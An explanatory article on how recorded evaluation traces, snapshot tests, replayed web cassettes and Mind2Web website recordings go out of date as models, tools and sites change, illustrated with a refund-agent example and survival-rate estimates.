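# How recorded evaluation traces go out of date as models, tools and prompts change

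## What recorded traces are and how they are reused

An evaluation trace is the stored record of one test run of an AI model or agent. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or sending a payment, and other software carries them out. Developers reuse traces because replaying one takes little compute, gives the same result every time and cannot send a real payment by accident. But the model, its instructions and the services around it keep changing after the recording, so a test built on the trace may describe a system that nobody runs any more.

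For example, a shop's support agent receives a complaint about order 812. The agent calls an order-lookup tool, which returns the item, a kettle, and its price, 40 dollars. The agent then calls a refund tool with the order number and the amount, and the payment service confirms the refund. Finally, the agent tells the customer that 40 dollars are on the way. The model has taken three steps, consisting of two tool calls and a closing message.

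### The record and its parts

The trace of this run holds the agent's instructions (the prompt), the customer's complaint, both calls, both answers and the closing message. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. Here, the outcome is whether a refund exists in the shop's database, which cannot be determined from a file that stores only messages.

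Researchers often work with less detailed traces. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines a trace as a sequence of tool calls, each a tool name with its arguments, followed by a final response. That is enough to compare two runs, but sending the same requests to a model again also requires the full messages, the tool definitions that the model saw and the request settings. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared several existing trace formats, found none that kept enough information to resend the requests word for word, and released 10,056 recorded sessions that do keep it.

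Testers name pieces of a trace by how they are used. A *fixture* is recorded data that a test uses in place of a live service. In the kettle example, the test plays back the order service's recorded answer, so it never contacts the shop. If a fixture consists of web responses, programmers call the file a *cassette*. A *snapshot* is a saved output, such as the closing message, that a test compares with later outputs. The comparison can be strict or loose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code that runs an agent again and compares its sequence of tools with a stored one, but requires only that the final answer be close in meaning.

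Checking whether the new result is right requires what software testers call an *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Formally, it is a function that maps a sequence of inputs and observed responses to true or false, though it need not have an answer for every sequence. For order 812, the oracle could be the stored message, a rule ("exactly one refund, order 812, amount 40"), a person who reads the trace, or a second language model with scoring instructions, called a *grader*.

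Oracles make two kinds of error. Barr and colleagues compare an oracle D with an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), so a *wrong pass*, where the test accepts bad behaviour, violates soundness. D is complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)), so a *wrong failure*, where the test rejects good behaviour, violates completeness. A snapshot that requires the closing message to match word for word is incomplete from the start, since there are many good ways to tell someone about a refund.

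A *regression* is a behaviour that was acceptable in an earlier version and is worse in a later one. Barr and colleagues point out that using old recordings to look for regressions assumes the previous version can serve as the oracle. It can when a developer fixes a bug and the desired behaviour hasn't changed. If the developer adds a feature, such as exchanges, the old oracle has to be extended. If the shop lowers its refund limit to 30 dollars, the recorded answer for order 812 is now wrong, and someone has to write a new one.

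A difference between versions is only a reason to inspect the affected requests, since the update may have improved them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures such differences as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome for the same request, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a person or authorising an action. The measure misses changes within a type. If the old agent refunded 40 dollars and the new one refunds 400, both have authorised an action, so the measure does not count this as a difference.

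### Four uses of one trace

*Re-grading* takes the least computing of these uses. The trace stays unchanged and the model under test does not run; only the oracle, which grades the trace, does. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) *Scoring Workflow*, part of the manual for its Inspect testing software, shows how a single command applies a different scorer to a stored log and adds the new scores beside the old ones. A shop could re-grade its old traces on whether the agent had checked the customer's identity before paying. For order 812 it had not, regardless of the first grader's score. Re-grading supports claims about the grader, such as that two graders disagree on the same file, and about the old model, but not about a new model, because none was run. It can also expose faults in the test itself. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review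 of 6,390 stored test transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use.

In *full replay*, every model output and tool answer comes from the record, and the ordinary program code between them runs live. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes this as a test of the deterministic "glue code" on real recorded inputs. Suppose a programmer rewrites the module that turns the model's refund call into a payment request. Full replay runs the module on the recorded call, with order 812 and the amount 40, and shows whether it produces the right request. The result applies only to that code on that input. It would stay the same if the team deleted half the prompt or switched to a much worse model, because the test never sends the prompt to any model.

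*Partial replay* runs some steps live and takes the rest from the recorded trace. A developer can freeze the model's calls and run the tools, which gives evidence about the tools' code. For example, a programmer who has added a spending cap to the refund tool can feed it the recorded call for 40 dollars, in a sandbox, and see whether the cap blocks it. A developer can also freeze the tools' answers and let a new model choose its own calls, which gives evidence about the model, but only in situations the trace covers. If the model makes a call that isn't in the trace, there is no true answer to return. Even a trivial difference can cause a miss, since *812* as a number and *"812"* as text may count as separate requests. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, calls such misses unavoidable even after extensive recording in advance, and fills the gaps with answers that another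 language model makes up from similar recorded ones.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, describes a form of partial replay that serves recorded responses up to a chosen point and runs everything after it live. The replay stops if a request no longer matches the record. The procedure's guarantee covers only the part before the chosen point, and it holds only if the program behaves the same way given the same recorded values and the tester has reset or isolated the outside state. A refund tool that also reads today's date would break the first condition.

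The fourth use, *prefix replay*, directly tests a *candidate model*, the new model that the recording is meant to provide evidence about. The tester freezes the conversation at some point and lets the candidate write what comes next. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the basic step as taking a recent conversation, removing the old model's response and generating a new one with the candidate. For order 812, the tester could cut the conversation just after the order lookup and see whether the candidate also refunds 40 dollars. The result supports a claim about the candidate's next response in that situation. But the old model chose to look up the order, so the data are *off-policy*, meaning that a model other than the one being evaluated produced them. The replay therefore can't show whether the candidate would have begun differently,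 for example by asking for a photograph of the kettle.

### What can change after the recording

Eight things around the refund agent can change while the file stays the same. Each can make either error in a test more likely, depending on which parts run live.

| What changes | How the test could fail wrongly | How the test could pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) | The new model reads the refund policy first, then correctly refunds 40 dollars; the file has no answer for the policy lookup. | The new model would refund 400 dollars; full replay still uses the old model's call for 40. |
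| Serving software (the programs that run the model) | An update shifts the wording slightly, and a text snapshot no longer matches. | An update garbles tool calls; the recorded call enters the test after that stage, intact. |
| Prompt | A new line asks for an apology, and the correct message differs from the snapshot. | An edit deletes the refund limit; full replay never shows the prompt to a model. |
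| Tool definitions | The refund tool now takes cents; the correct call for 4,000 does not match the recorded 40. | The refund tool now takes cents; the old call would pay 40 cents, but the fixture still confirms 40 dollars. |
| Tool answers | The order service adds a delivery date, and a snapshot of the whole trace differs. | The service now omits the price of some orders; the fixture always supplies it. |
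| Outside world | Order 812 has had its refund; an agent with live tools rightly declines, and the rule expects 40 dollars. | The shop has lowered its limit to 30 dollars; the rule still accepts 40. |
| Users | Many customers now prefer a replacement, so the agent asks which they want; the recorded customer cannot reply. | Customers have learned to argue for larger refunds; the one in the file never tries. |
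| Grader | A new grader demands a reference number that nobody requires. | A more lenient grader accepts "refunded" without looking for the refund call. |

A wrong pass is more likely to go unnoticed than a wrong failure, because somebody has to find out why a test failed but nobody has a reason to investigate one that passed. The more of a run the developer freezes, the more changes the test can miss while still passing.

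Tool results often change without causing an error. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, repeated the tool calls of 246 recorded runs against live services. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% gave the same result. Nearly all the others also succeeded but returned something different; a changed interface or missing data explained only 0.4%. The share of identical results varied by subject, from 90% for software-development tools to 19–25% for scholarly and government search. A team that renews its fixtures only after seeing error messages would miss almost all of these changes.

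Changes in serving software are harder to identify from outside. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change was the cause. That may be right, but one pair of outputs cannot rule out ordinary variation between runs, and users of a hosted model usually have no record of what changed behind the interface.

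### How long a new model stays on the recorded path

Frozen tool answers are only useful while the candidate keeps making the calls that the file can answer. The simplest model of this supposes that the candidate repeats each recorded step with probability $p$, provided it has repeated all the earlier ones. The chance that it is still on the recorded path after $T$ steps is then

$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^T.$$

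At $p = 0.95$, the three-step refund trace survives intact 86% of the time, a 10-step trace about 60%, a 50-step trace 8%, and a 100-step trace 0.6%. Half of all runs have diverged from the recorded path by step 14. Small differences in $p$ greatly affect long traces. Raising $p$ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from 0.6% to 37%.

The formula assumes that $p$ is the same at every step and for every task, and that a run that leaves the recorded path never returns to it. In practice, $p$ surely differs at least between tasks. If the candidate always repeats the recorded steps on half the tasks and repeats each step with probability 0.90 on the other half, the average is still 0.95, but about 50% of 50-step traces survive instead of the 8% the formula gives. The tester must also decide what counts as the same step. Yagubyan found that final messages matched exactly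 in under 5% of comparisons between identical runs, while the order of tools was mostly stable, so $p$ can be close to 0 or close to 1 for the same pair of runs, depending on what the tester compares. Even when the model has not changed, $p$ stays below 1. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, counted an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences in ten identical runs.

Measurements confirm that $p$ is not constant. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, took recorded runs of two small open models on software-repair tasks, rebuilt the state of the computer at a chosen step and let the other model take over. When the handover came 30% of the way through a run, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases, which puts $p$ at about a quarter for that step. The rate was 55% for early and late handovers combined, which implies roughly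 35% for those at the 70% mark. A different model therefore seems more likely to follow the recorded path late in a run. The study compared the exact text of commands, so a harmless rewording counted as a difference, and the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own; stronger models might give quite different values. Still, 0.95 looks high for $p$ after a switch between models.

An agent can depart from the recorded steps and still complete the task, for example by looking up a customer's payment method before issuing a 40-dollar refund. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The company advises developers to grade an agent's result rather than its route. That advice is hard to follow when tools can only replay recorded responses. *DynamicMCPBench*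 (Kamiński and colleagues) accepts any recorded route to the required result, but a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, so the benchmark scores a new route as a failure.

Not every departure is harmless, however. In Yagubyan's 1,140 runs, success was related to variation in which tools the agent used, but had no clear relation to variation in the arguments of tool calls. Combinations of model and task with stable tool sequences were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the less stable ones. Harder tasks may cause both the variation in tool use and the errors. For the refund agent, a differently worded lookup probably deserves less suspicion than a missing one.

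## Snapshot tests and recorded web responses in ordinary software

Programmers were saving outputs and replaying web responses years before they used recordings to test AI agents. Ordinary code is easier to test this way because it usually gives the same output for the same input. If a new output differs from the recorded one, something has probably changed.

### A snapshot test, step by step

Jest, a JavaScript testing framework, made snapshot tests popular. Suppose a developer adds a snapshot test for a function that writes a shop's refund notices. According to *Snapshot Testing*, a page of Jest's manual, the first run has no stored snapshot to compare against, so Jest saves the function's output to a file and the test passes. The developer commits this file along with the code. On each later run, Jest compares the new output with the file. If they differ, the test fails and Jest prints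 the differences. The developer then decides whether the change is a bug or deliberate. If it is a bug, the developer fixes the code. Otherwise, the developer runs Jest with `--updateSnapshot`, which replaces the stored output with the new one.

This procedure doesn't check that the first output was correct. *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?* (Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a related kind of test, which compares screenshots. The test flagged a change in a page's layout, but a developer argued that the new layout was right and the stored screenshot was wrong, because its left column was too wide.

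The update command can also turn a new bug into the expected output. Suppose the stored notice for order 812 reads:

`Refund issued: order 812, 40.00 dollars`

A developer rewords the notice and, in the same edit, accidentally deletes the division that converts cents into dollars. The function now produces:

`We have refunded order 812: 4000.00 dollars`

The test correctly fails. But the developer expected a failure because of the new wording, so he glances at the first few words and runs the update command. The snapshot now contains the wrong amount, 4000.00, and the test passes. When a colleague later restores the division, the test fails because the correct amount no longer matches the snapshot, and the colleague may well conclude that the repair was the mistake.

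By default, the command regenerates every failing snapshot. If the rewording changes thirty notices and the bug affects one of them, the command accepts all thirty, including the one with the bug. Jest's documentation advises developers to fix any real bugs before they run the command. Jest also has a mode that steps through the failures one at a time.

The choice is much easier when developers intend no change in behaviour, as when they reorganise legacy code, which people still depend on but may not fully understand. *Understanding Snapshot Testing in Practice* (Cruz, 2024), a master's dissertation, traces snapshot testing to the "characterization tests" that Michael Feathers proposed for this situation. The developer records what the code does now, right or wrong, and checks that it does the same afterwards. If the shop's old price calculator always rounds half a cent down, the accounting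 software may rely on that, so the developer wants the snapshot to include it. Until the reorganisation is finished, every difference is suspect and there is rarely a good reason to run the update command.

The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2020) calls the value of snapshots for legacy systems "undeniable" but warns against using them as the main kind of test. Snapshot tests check a component's exact output rather than its behaviour, and Thoughtworks has seen developers habitually delete a failing snapshot and generate another. It recommends tests that imitate what a user would do.

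### How developers use snapshots

Cruz first reviewed 50 blog posts, forum discussions and other documents by practitioners, selected from the top 100 results of a Google search. The most common benefit mentioned was that snapshot tests are easy to write (27 documents), followed by the prevention of regressions (19). The most common drawback was fragility (14), because any change to the output, however harmless, makes the test fail. Other drawbacks were failures that give too little context to interpret (11), snapshots that grow too large (8), the need for a person to check the results (6), and intermittent failures caused by values such as dates (3). These counts reflect how often practitioners write about a problem, which may differ from how often it occurs.

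For the second part of the dissertation, Cruz drew a random sample of 380 snapshot tests from 569 open-source projects. About 48% tested user interfaces, and 89% tested normal behaviour rather than errors. Cruz identified two "test smells", which are patterns that make tests hard to maintain. Twenty-nine tests were unusually long, the longest at around 300 lines, and seven contained branching logic that made them hard to follow. The median test had only 14 lines, but this count excludes snapshots kept in separate files. At least 61% of the tests stored their snapshots that way, so the stored outputs may be much longer. Cruz did not examine whether the stored outputs were correct.

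He also collected 21,910 test runs from the continuous integration (CI) systems of 260 projects. These systems run tests automatically when developers submit code. Most of the 322 workflows succeeded at least 80% of the time. Of the 6,402 runs that failed, 1,129 failed because of snapshots. The dissertation gives this as 5% of failures, but it is 5% of all runs and about 18% of failures.

Cruz suggests that there may be few snapshot failures because developers follow good practices, or because they resolve failures on their own computers before submitting code. If the second explanation is right, the success rates are weak evidence about the quality of the snapshots. The developer who accepted the 4,000-dollar refund would have submitted the new snapshot along with the bug, and the CI run would have passed.

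How often developers accept snapshot updates unread still seems to be unmeasured. The dissertation gives no figure and leaves a survey of developers and a study of snapshot histories to future work. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, have since surveyed 60 developers with experience of the method. Ten (16.7%) named overlooked problems or accidental updates as a difficulty, and 17 (28.3%) said that results were hard to review. One wrote that large snapshots end up "ignored or updated without thought". But the share of developers who mention a problem could differ greatly from the share of updates that nobody reads. Fujita and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that 8.2% of commits (saved sets of code changes) update snapshot files, but this doesn't measure how many of those updates went unread. Watanabe and colleagues studied 307 proposed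 code changes with screenshot tests, but left separating deliberate from accidental differences to future work.

Fujita and colleagues inserted small artificial bugs into the code of 51 projects, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and counted how many made a test fail. Among bugs in code that the tests actually ran, snapshot tests caught a median of 52%, other tests 53%, and the two together 68%. On this measure, snapshot tests did about as well as other tests and caught partly different bugs.

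The experiment counts a bug as caught once a test fails, whatever the developer does next. If developers accept a share $u$ of failures unread, whether or not there is a bug behind them, snapshot tests alone stop about

$$52\% \times (1-u)$$

of the bugs. At $u = 0.2$ that would be 42%. Bugs already in the stored snapshots are outside the measurement altogether, because the experiment starts from a set of tests that all pass.

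### Recorded web responses

A snapshot stores a program's output, while a cassette stores the responses a program receives from a web service. VCR, a Ruby library, made this kind of recording easy, and VCR.py and Betamax brought the same design to Python. The first time a test runs, the library sends the request to the real service and records the response. On later runs, it intercepts the request and returns the recording. VCR.py's *Usage* describes the resulting tests as fast, deterministic and accurate. They stay fast and deterministic as long as the file exists, but their accuracy is certain only on the day of the recording, because the service may change afterwards.

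The library finds a recorded response in a cassette by matching the new request against the recorded ones. By default, according to VCR.py's *Configuration*, it compares the method (such as GET for fetching data or POST for sending it) and the web address, but not the headers or the body. A refund request would normally carry its amount in the body, so if a bug changes the amount from 40 dollars to 400, the request still matches and the cassette still returns the confirmation for 40. Developers can choose to compare bodies too, which would catch this bug, but then a new timestamp in the body also prevents a match. An update to the replay software can also make a recording unusable. When VCR.py changed how it removes private fields from certain web forms, users who compare bodies were told to record some of their cassettes again.

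The record mode determines what happens on a miss, when a request has no match in the cassette. VCR.py has four modes, with the same behaviour as Ruby's VCR:

| Mode | Request is in the cassette | Request is not in the cassette |
|---|---|---|
| `once` (default) | Replays the answer | Raises an error, or records the answer if no cassette exists yet |
| `new_episodes` | Replays the answer | Contacts the live service and records the answer |
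| `none` | Replays the answer | Raises an error |
| `all` | Contacts the live service and records the answer | Contacts the live service and records the answer |

An error when no recording matches a request is inconvenient but safe. In `new_episodes` mode, however, a refund request whose address differs slightly from the recorded one would go to the live payment service without warning, and could pay a customer real money. The manual recommends `none` for code that makes potentially dangerous requests.

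No mode that replays a recorded response can reveal that the service has changed. Suppose the payment service starts rejecting refund requests that don't state a currency. The shop's code doesn't send one, so every real refund now fails. But the test still passes, because it sends the old request and receives the recorded confirmation. If a programmer then adds the currency, a test that compares request bodies fails, because the corrected request isn't in the cassette.

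### Defences

Small snapshots make differences easier to read. In the refund example, a test that stored only the amount would have shown only the change from 40.00 to 4000.00, and the rewording would not have made it fail. WordPress' *Overusing snapshots*, a guide for people who contribute code to the publishing software, goes further and recommends replacing most snapshots in tests of the whole application with explicit checks for the expected result. The guide says this loses some coverage, since such a test checks only what its writer thought of. Cruz's remedy for overlong tests is to move the snapshot to a separate file, which shortens the test but leaves the reviewer with just as much to read.

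Some fields change on every run, such as dates and random identifiers, and a snapshot that includes them always fails. Jest lets developers mask these fields by storing a type in place of a value, so that any date or any number passes. The test then no longer checks the value, so a refund amount masked as "any number" would pass at both 40 and 4,000. Where the developer controls the source of the variation, it is better to fix the value, for example by making the clock return the same time in every test, so that the test can still check the exact date.

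Reviewing the differences was the most common advice in Cruz's documents, appearing in 13 of the 50. Jest makes this easier by storing snapshots in readable text files that colleagues can review along with the code. On a CI server, Jest writes new snapshots only if the developer requests it, because a new snapshot always passes.

Some evidence suggests that people look at screenshot test results. Watanabe and colleagues found a median of 10 comments on accepted changes with linked screenshot tests, compared with 1 on changes that only included images. One of the tests exposed an unintended colour change that came from an earlier edit to unrelated files. But the researchers selected changes where somebody had already posted a link to the test results, and those changes were also larger, so the extra discussion may have little to do with the tests. The sample would also leave out updates that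 nobody discussed.

The simplest defence for cassettes is to re-record them on a schedule. VCR's *Automatic Re-recording* gives an example with a seven-day interval. The library records a response on 1 November, and the server then changes its response. The test still receives the old response on 7 November, but on 9 November the library contacts the server again and the test receives the new one. If tests run constantly and the service changes at a random moment, a seven-day interval hides the change for about three and a half days on average and seven at most.

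In practice, re-recording can happen later than the interval specifies. VCR's source code ignores the interval in `none` mode, and if there is no internet connection, it uses the old cassette and only logs a note. Re-recording also repeats the original requests, so a refund test would need a test version of the payment service. Tests may also start to fail when nobody has changed the code. One developer on GitHub, with more than 200 cassettes, found re-recording by hand tedious but rejected automatic re-recording because tests would drop their recordings "randomly".

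Automatic re-recording has the same weakness as the update command. If the order service develops a fault and returns a price of 4 dollars for the kettle, the library stores that answer as the new recording. The error goes unnoticed unless the test checks the price or somebody reads the changes to the cassette.

A contract test avoids this by comparing the recording with the live service without overwriting the recording. A scheduled job sends the recorded requests to the service and reports any answer that no longer fits the record. In the currency example, the job would report a rejected refund at its next run, while the ordinary tests continued to pass. Re-recording at a set interval is a rough substitute. O'Reilly's *Smoke Tests and VCR Options*, part of a book on testing web applications, points out that this lets one test also serve as a smoke test, a quick check that the code still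 works with the live service. But the check happens only when the interval expires, and the new recording overwrites the evidence of what changed.

The hard part of a contract test is deciding which differences matter. Kamiński and colleagues found that live services often return something different without any error, so a test for exact equality could raise an alarm most of the time. Comparing only field names and types would raise far fewer alarms, but it would miss a refund limit that fell from 50 dollars to 30, because both are numbers. The shop would need a separate check on that value.

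## Recordings of websites: Mind2Web from 2023 to now

Besides web responses, testers record complete visits to a website, including every click and typed word, and replay them later in a browser. Replaying a visit on the live site can fail because the page may have changed and the browser may not find the button that was originally clicked. Storing the pages with the recording keeps the clicks working, but only on a copy of the old site.

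### How a recorded click finds its button

Record-and-replay tools such as Selenium IDE store each step as an action, a locator and, if needed, a value to type or select. A *locator* describes an element of the page, such as a button or text field, so that the tool can find it. Suppose a tester records a click on the "Refund" button of the web page where the shop's staff issue refunds. The locator could identify the button by an attribute in the page's code, such as `id=refund-button`, or by its position, as in `//form/input[2]`, the second input element in the form.

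Either locator can stop working while the page remains easy for a person to use. If a developer renames the ID to `refund-btn`, the first locator finds nothing and the test halts. If a developer puts a "Replace" button before "Refund", the second locator finds "Replace" and the test clicks it.

In *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) counted breakages in recorded tests across 453 versions of eight open-source web applications. She recorded tests on the first version of each application, ran them on the next, repaired what broke and repeated the process for each later version. Of the 1,065 breakages, 73.62% came from locators that no longer worked, usually because an attribute such as an ID or a name had changed or disappeared. Another 15.21% involved values, such as an option missing from a drop-down list. The rest came from pop-up boxes, page reloads and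 time limits on user sessions. Hammoudi also published this work with Rothermel and Tonella.

Hammoudi counted every cause separately, so one line of a test could count as three breakages. Each new version still caused only about 2.4 breakages on average, in sets that eventually held 36 to 57 tests. Most tests kept working after any single update, but breakages accumulated over dozens of updates.

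*WATERFALL*, a follow-up paper by Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco, distinguishes a test breakage from a test failure. A test breaks when it halts because it no longer fits the application, and it fails when it runs until an oracle reports a fault in the program. A breakage is thus a wrong failure, and an engineer has to work out which has happened. But an outdated locator can also cause a wrong pass. In an example from Hammoudi's thesis, a developer removes the name field from a car registration form, and a locator that counts elements then selects "Female" instead of "Male". The test continues, and halts only when an expected warning about the empty name field doesn't appear. Without that check, it would have filled in the form wrongly and passed.

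*WATERFALL* also shows that small, frequent repairs work better than rare, large ones. Hammoudi and her co-authors took an existing program that repairs locators by comparing two versions of a page, and ran it on every intermediate version instead of only on major releases. This increased its effectiveness by 209%. In their example, a username field gets a new class and value in one version and a new name in the next. The program can still recognise the field by its name after the first change, but the field has no attributes in common between the first and last versions.

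### What Mind2Web recorded

For *Mind2Web* (2023), Deng, Gu and colleagues recorded website visits to train and test AI agents that use the web. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to propose realistic tasks on popular American websites and carry them out in a browser. The researchers checked every demonstration and discarded 61 of 2,411 tasks, leaving 2,350 on 137 sites. A task takes 7.3 actions on average. Each action consists of a page element and an operation (click, type or select).

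For each task, Mind2Web includes copies of the pages, their layout and the full network traffic. The traffic file is close to a cassette (a recording of HTTP requests and responses that can be replayed), and Deng and colleagues suggest that future researchers could use it to let an agent explore a little beyond the recorded pages. But the dataset records only one sequence of actions per task, even where a site offers several ways to complete it.

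### Old recordings on current sites

Zhang, Yao and colleagues, in *Who's to Blame?* (2025), tested how well these recordings still worked on live websites. Their program found each recorded element in the stored page, chose the most stable locator available and produced a Selenium script. They excluded 17 sites, some of which had closed or blocked automated browsers, leaving 2,052 tests across 120 sites. In late 2024, about a year and a half after the recording, they ran the longest test for each site, and all 120 failed.

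That result overstates how much the websites had changed. Zhang and colleagues don't report running the scripts on the sites as they were in 2023, and some scripts would probably have failed even then. In 66 of the 120 tests, limitations of Selenium contributed to the failure. On the American Kennel Club's site, for example, Selenium didn't scroll far enough to click a button. In 24 tests, the script acted before the page was ready.

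The researchers then repaired the tests by hand, fixing one failed step at a time until each test passed at least twice. When they ran all 120 again about six months later, 98 (81.7%) had broken. This is much better evidence of ageing, because every test had recently worked.

| Cause | Tests affected in late 2024 (of 120) | Repaired tests that broke again (of 98) |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly chosen locator | 99 | 24 |
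| Incidental change to the page | 69 | 50 |
| Outdated input, such as a fixed date | 42 | 5 |
| Changed workflow, such as an extra step | 30 | 12 |
| Selenium could not find the element | 29 | 0 |
| Selenium did not wait correctly | 26 | 1 |
| Script acted before the page was ready | 24 | 2 |

A test could have several causes in the first run, but the second column assigns only one to each test. The table omits four rarer causes from that column. Problems with Selenium almost disappeared after the repairs, which supports the view that many of them had little to do with the sites' age. Incidental page changes became the main cause. Some of these changes altered or removed attributes that developers normally add to give tests a stable reference.

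Zhang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3 model to repair the 98 broken tests. They gave it the code, the error message, the line that failed, a labelled screenshot and a list of the labelled elements, and it proposed up to five fixes. At least one fix got past the failed step in 81 cases (82.7%), although the paper's counts by cause add up to 80. The model repaired 46 of the 50 tests broken by incidental page changes and all five with outdated input, but none of those with timing problems or unexpected pop-ups.

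Counting a repair as a success whenever the test gets past a step is a weak criterion, because a fix that clicked "Replace" instead of "Refund" could meet it. A team that accepts such repairs automatically takes the same risk as a developer who updates snapshots without reading the differences. Current models would probably repair more tests than o3 did, but someone would still have to check that each repaired test does the original task.

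### The half-life of a repaired test

The follow-up gives a rough estimate of how fast these tests wear out. Suppose that a working test has the same chance of breaking in every month, regardless of its age. The share of tests still working after $t$ months is then $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the breaking rate. Since 22 of 120 tests survived six months,

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(120/22)}{6} \approx 0.283 \text{ per month}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx 2.45 \text{ months}.$$

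Half of the tests would break within about two and a half months, though with only 120 tests, the true figure could be anywhere from two to about three months from sampling error alone. At the same rate, 0.6% of tests would still work after 18 months, which is less than one of the 120. No tests passed in the first run, which fits this estimate, but faults in the scripts could have produced the same result.

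The breakage rate is unlikely to be constant, because websites differ. Fragile tests break early, and the tests that remain are mostly on sites that rarely change. Suppose 15% of the tests are on sites that never change and the other 85% break at a constant rate. The same 22 of 120 would survive six months, but half of the tests would break within about seven weeks. After a year, 15% would still work, compared with 3% under the simple formula. A single follow-up isn't enough to tell which of these two cases is right.

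Some tests also break because a date has passed. A test that books a hotel room for 15 March may work until then and fail from then on. A complete redesign can break every test on a site at once.

Research on other software also suggests that failure rates change as tests age. *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?* (Feldt, 2013) analysed over half a million runs of 1,620 tests at Ericsson. In the larger of its two data sets, the share of runs that failed fell from 11.0% in a test's first year to 4.7% in the second and 0.3% in the fourth. The comparison is loose because Ericsson controlled the software under test and many of the failures may have been real bugs. Zhang and colleagues cite Feldt for a typical test half-life of 5 to 12 months, but this is the time it takes for the failure rate to halve. Almost all of Ericsson's tests stayed in use throughout.

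Test length also matters because each additional step can break, and Zhang and colleagues chose the longest test for each site. If steps break independently and at the same rate, a test with half as many steps has twice the half-life, or about five months.

A recording can also remain useful to a person long after the script made from it has stopped working. A renamed button ID breaks a script, but a person following the recording wouldn't notice it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 random Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated route. Their paper appeared not quite two years after the recordings were made, so the recordings' half-life by this standard is around two years, compared with two and a half months for the repaired scripts.

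### Scoring agents on stored pages

Most researchers who used Mind2Web didn't replay its clicks on live sites. They showed an agent the stored pages and compared its choices with the recorded ones. Such a test never breaks. The film rental company Redbox has shut down its website, for example, but an agent can still earn points on the stored copy. (Tool interfaces disappear too, with similar effects on tests that recorded them.)

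Deng and colleagues score agents with a form of prefix replay, one step at a time. At each step, the agent receives the task, the stored page and the list of recorded actions so far, and chooses the next action. *Element accuracy* is the share of steps at which it picks an acceptable element. *Step success* also requires the right operation, including any text to type. A task succeeds only if every step does.

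Suppose someone recorded the task of finding a shop's cheapest kettle by typing "kettle" into the search box, pressing "Search" and sorting the results by price. An agent that opens the "Kitchen" category instead can also reach the kettles, but its first step counts as an error because it chose a different element. The tester then shows it the stored search results and a history in which somebody has typed "kettle". The recording doesn't include the pages on the agent's own route, so the test can't show whether that route would have worked.

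Even a perfect agent would lose points this way. If it chose the recorded option 90% of the time at each step, it would be scored as completing a seven-step task in only $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of cases. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method marks some correct choices as wrong. They tried to reduce these errors by accepting equivalent elements on the same page, but this didn't catch every case. *ScribeAgent* (2024), a paper on an agent trained on workflow data, describes correct choices that were rejected because the agent selected an element with the same function nested more deeply in the page's code. Mind2Web's scoring also requires an agent to type into a field immediately, while ScribeAgent clicks on the field first.

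The best model in the original paper reached 52.0% step success on sites seen in training, but completed 5.2% of whole tasks. If each step independently had a 52% chance of success, the model would complete about 1% of seven-step tasks, so the errors were probably concentrated in certain tasks. Short tasks are also easier to complete without an error.

Stored pages can also make an agent look better than it is. In 30 of Zhang and colleagues' 120 tests, the site's workflow no longer matched the recording. An agent that repeats the 2023 steps for such a task gets a full score on the stored pages, though it might get stuck on the current site. Pop-ups from the site itself disrupted eight of the tests, and stored pages don't include pop-ups added after the recording.

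### The same tasks on stored and live pages

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on 90 Mind2Web tasks. They built SeeAct, an agent in which OpenAI's GPT-4V model describes the next action from a screenshot and another step matches that description to a page element. They ran SeeAct and two text-only models first on stored pages and then on the live sites. A person watched each live run, stopped actions with real consequences, such as placing an order, and judged whether the agent had completed the task.

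| Agent | Stored pages, no wrong step allowed | Stored pages, one wrong step allowed | Live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person selecting the element it described | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

Of the three fully automatic agents, FLAN-T5-XL did best on stored pages and worst on live ones. When every step had to be correct, the agents completed only four, one and three of the 90 tasks on stored pages, too few to rank them. But with one wrong step allowed, FLAN-T5-XL completed 22 and SeeAct 11. On live sites, SeeAct completed 34 and FLAN-T5-XL eight, so a developer who chose between the two using the recordings would have picked the one that did worse on live sites.

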